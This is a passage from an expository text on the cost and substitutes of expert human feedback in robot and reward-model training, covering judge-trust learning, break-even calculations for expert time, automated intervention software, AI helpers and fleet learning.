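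A system can also estimate reliability from the answers themselves. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) give each judge a trust value, which replaces $\beta$ in the formula above, and learn it together with the reward. Trust becomes positive for judges who agree with the emerging reward and moves towards zero for those who answer at random. It becomes negative for judges who consistently prefer the worse clip, so the system learns from the reverse of their answers. In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, one of four judges always gave the wrong answer. The method reached about 85% success, the next best method about half that, and PEBBLE almost none.

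The method needs more reliable judges than consistently wrong ones. The formula depends only on the product of trust and reward difference, so reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. Training settles on whichever version the majority supports. It found the intended reward in all 200 runs with three reliable judges and one consistently wrong judge, but never with one reliable judge and three consistently wrong ones.

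This is a serious limitation where experts are scarce. Suppose three laypeople consistently prefer the larger of two doses because it acts faster, and the only specialist consistently prefers the smaller. The method would learn the laypeople's preference and reverse the specialist's answers. Hosseini and colleagues also warn against reversing the answers of people who have different values, as patients and doctors may. The method also gives each judge a single trust value for all questions, so it can't account for the heart specialist being unreliable only on skin complaints.

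*PrefMoE* (2026) divides the reward model into parts that can learn different patterns of preference. When the same number of comparisons came from 100 annotators instead of 10, its performance barely changed, while the other methods tested got worse. The method can handle disagreement between annotators, but it doesn't determine who is right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a system that pays to consult an expert and may then correct the expert's answer. On all four of its data streams, choosing when and whom to ask cost less than asking every expert in turn or never asking.

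### When feedback pays for itself

Even well-chosen questions can cost more than they are worth. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests that differed in accuracy and price. A program that vaccinated patients without ever testing them earned slightly more on average than the one that chose when to test, probably because it spent nothing on tests. But it never identified the most effective vaccine, information that would have been valuable to anyone who continued vaccinating after the trial.

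The third premise of the argument says that feedback costs less than the trials it saves. As a rule, feedback pays when

$$N \times c > M \times w,$$

where $N$ is the number of trials saved, $c$ the cost of a trial, $M$ the number of expert minutes and $w$ the cost of a minute. Dividing the saving by $w$ gives the longest time an expert can spend before the feedback costs more than it saves. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

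| Setting | Trials saved | Cost per trial | Total saving | Expert's cost per minute | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated game | 1,000,000 | $0.00001 | $10 | $1 | 10 minutes |
| Robot cell | 500 | $1 | $500 | $1 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Hospital specialist, simulated patients | 10,000 | $0.01 | $100 | $5 | 20 minutes |

Ten minutes is hardly enough to explain the game to the expert, so the programmer would do better to let the computer train without expert help, as AlphaGo Zero's designers did.

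Expert time is much better value in the robot cell. Suppose the robot would need 700 one-minute attempts alone, but 200 with an operator watching every one. The operator's time costs $200, and avoiding 500 attempts saves $500. The extra cost is even lower if someone has to be there anyway to reset the parts.

In 20 minutes, the specialist could give ten verdicts at two minutes each, which are unlikely to save 10,000 trials. With real patients, preventing one harmful trial could justify any amount of a specialist's time, but the hospital would not allow such a trial. The specialist's time is therefore better spent on work that the rule doesn't measure, such as choosing the reward, forbidding dangerous doses and rejecting a bad policy. The rule can't be applied to Hopper's backflip either, because the robot would never have learned it without a reward function, so there is no number of unaided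 trials to compare with.

How widely the result will be used also matters. If an expert spends ten hours teaching a reward model that 50 robots share, that is 12 minutes of expert time per robot.

### Why scarcity cuts both ways

Expert time costs more when experts are scarce, which makes it more important to get as much training as possible from each answer they give. Reward models do this well, as the Atari experiments with non-expert judges showed.

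The scarcity of specialists also limits how much feedback the method can use. A specialist who can spare two hours a week and needs two minutes per verdict would give 60 verdicts a week. At that rate, the 5,500 answers used for each Atari game would take about 92 weeks. Having three specialists judge every case would catch some individual mistakes, but it would occupy all three for the same 92 weeks. Watching for rare dangers is even less practical, because training a blocker takes more human hours as accidents become less common. Feedback from specialists is therefore most useful when a few answers make a large difference, or when somebody can turn the specialists' knowledge into instructions, limits or software.

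### Software that takes over the corrections

In robotics, the job that takes the most expert time is often watching for trouble and taking the controls. *UniIntervene*, published in June 2026, describes software that does most of this work. Its design is based on the observation that operators step in mostly because the robot isn't making progress, rather than because it is about to break something.

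The software estimates how much of the task is complete, as a value $V$ between 0 and 1. It then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\,(\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}),$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in value over one step. A brief drop, as when the robot adjusts its grip, has little effect if progress soon resumes. A long standstill raises $R_t$ until the software steps in. It then searches a memory of earlier difficulties for the most similar one, looks up a better position that the robot reached later in that attempt, and steers towards it.

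On five tasks with a physical robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of the steps, 57% less than the 34.3% under HIL-SERL. Success rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper headlines as a gain of 8.6% relative to the original rate. The difference is seven more successes in 100 test attempts and could easily be chance.

The 57% covers only the training runs. Before training, the system needed recordings of successful and failed attempts to learn what progress looks like. Its recovery memory held 120 to 240 examples per task, selected from thousands of segments of earlier attempts, some of which contained human interventions. The software also builds on large pretrained vision and language models. A person still had to be ready to take over.

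The same laboratory's successor, *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), argues that help learned in advance stops fitting the robot as the robot improves. The new software therefore keeps learning, during training, which of three controllers should act: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or CodePolicy, a program that follows a plan for the task using the estimated positions of the objects. The software also periodically lets the policy work alone to test how much it can already do.

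| Method | Steps controlled by a person | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

These are averages over five tasks, only some of which appeared in the June paper. UniIntervene again needed far less human control than HIL-SERL, but this time it did not succeed more often.

Despite the figure of 0.77%, the robot had a lot of help while learning. People and software together controlled 56% of the steps, and software accounted for nearly all of that. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% over training, so the robot was working mostly on its own by the end.

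Much of the human knowledge is now in CodePolicy. The full method succeeded 88% and 85% of the time on the two tasks tested. Success fell to zero on both without CodePolicy, the same as with no help at all, and to 50% and 47% without the demonstration path. Choosing among the three controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave 75% and 80%, so the task plan contributed more than the learned choice of when to use it. Because the plan includes grasping as a separate step, CodePolicy can reopen the gripper after missing the ring and try again. A human operator would know to do this without a program, but would have to be there each time.

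### One demonstration and a set of rules

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) introduced AutoSERL, which replaces the live operator with simpler rules. Its designers studied when people stepped in under HIL-SERL, for example when the robot hovered around one spot, headed away from its target, met an obstacle or got stuck.

The rules use a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the current part of the recorded path, the system guides it back, but never to a part it has already passed. If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays the next section of the demonstration. When the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten such interventions, the system switches them off permanently so the robot can find a better way to do the task than the recorded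 one.

After eight minutes of training, AutoSERL inserted a USB plug in 50 out of 50 test attempts. SERL, which uses the same kind of learning without corrections, succeeded in 20 out of 50 after the same training time, even with 20 demonstrations. AutoSERL reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

People still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and, before training, choose two recovery points on the recorded path, including one where the part was in stable contact with its target. In these comparisons, the objects always started in the same positions, and every task involved bringing one held object to one target. The rules seem to suit that kind of task best. In the October comparison on other tasks, people still had to control 14.29% of AutoSERL's steps, and a third of the steps in towel folding. After closing its gripper without the ring,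 the robot returned to the recorded path and continued without it. A competing team ran that comparison, but this failure follows directly from the rules, which depend on the arm's position and not on what it is holding.

### General AI models as helpers and judges

A robot can also get help from another machine. In *PICA* (October 2026), a pretrained policy controls the robot most of the time while a small network monitors the policy's internal signals. When at least four of the network's last five readings suggest that the policy is likely to fail, the network calls GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model. Astra receives the camera images and up to five images from earlier successes. It can then return control to the policy immediately, move the arm to a position from one of those successes or steer the arm itself.

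On a physical robot arm, the success rate rose from 70.0% to 93.3% while Astra controlled 13.6% of the actions. Simulated tests show that the timing of the robot's requests for help matters. The unit of computation here is the token, a fragment of text or image that a model processes.

| Arrangement in simulation | Success | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Robot policy alone | 95.5% | none |
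| Astra checks every proposed action | 95.0% | 938,400 |
| PICA | 99.0% | 10,990 |
| Astra alone | 37.5% | 12.2 million |

Constant supervision cost about 85 times as much as PICA and did no better than leaving the robot alone. An AI helper is not always cheaper than a person. *PICA* cites another system in which Astra controlled the robot directly and each successful attempt cost $36.40, enough to pay an operator for more than half an hour at a dollar a minute.

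The robot policy in *PICA* doesn't learn from Astra's help, so the help improves reliability without shortening exploration, and the robot will keep needing it. The system also relies on earlier human work. The policy learned from large collections of demonstrations, the monitoring network needs data on which attempts succeeded, and Astra's knowledge comes largely from material that people produced.

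AI models can also replace some human judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that language models with access to tools were far more efficient than people at judging certain kinds of answers, and in most cases cheaper. It also found that some preferences are ill-defined even for people. When the training data mixed opposite preferences, the reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting. Even with AI judges, somebody still has to decide which preference the system should follow. On robots, AI judges have often rewarded attempts that only looked successful, so a person who knows which failures matter has to check these judges first.

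### Experience shared across 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) replaces further expert corrections with the successes of other robots. Up to 96 robots practise the same task with a shared policy. When one fails, the system takes up to three seconds of that robot's recording from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. Training then gives extra weight to what the successful robots did in those moments. For example, a robot that keeps dropping a phone at the edge of the box can learn from another that got the phone in from nearly the same position.

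Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. Across five tasks, the final policies each succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 test attempts on robots not used in training. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same time. The method therefore saves hours and expert corrections, but it does not reduce the number of trials, because a larger fleet makes more attempts.

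The starting policy already drew on a good deal of expertise. People had demonstrated the tasks and then corrected the robots as they practised, which produced the 79.2%. During the later training, operators still labelled every attempt and reset the objects, and this work grows with the number of robots. It takes much less skill than steering a robot, though, because operators only have to recognise a packed phone and put the parts back.

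None of these substitutes would be easy to use for choosing drug doses. They all rely on attempts that soon end in visible success or failure, and most rely on starting again. A hospital can pool the records of thousands of patients, as a fleet pools its attempts, but it can't return a patient to their earlier condition to try another dose. Survival alone also doesn't show that the dose was right.
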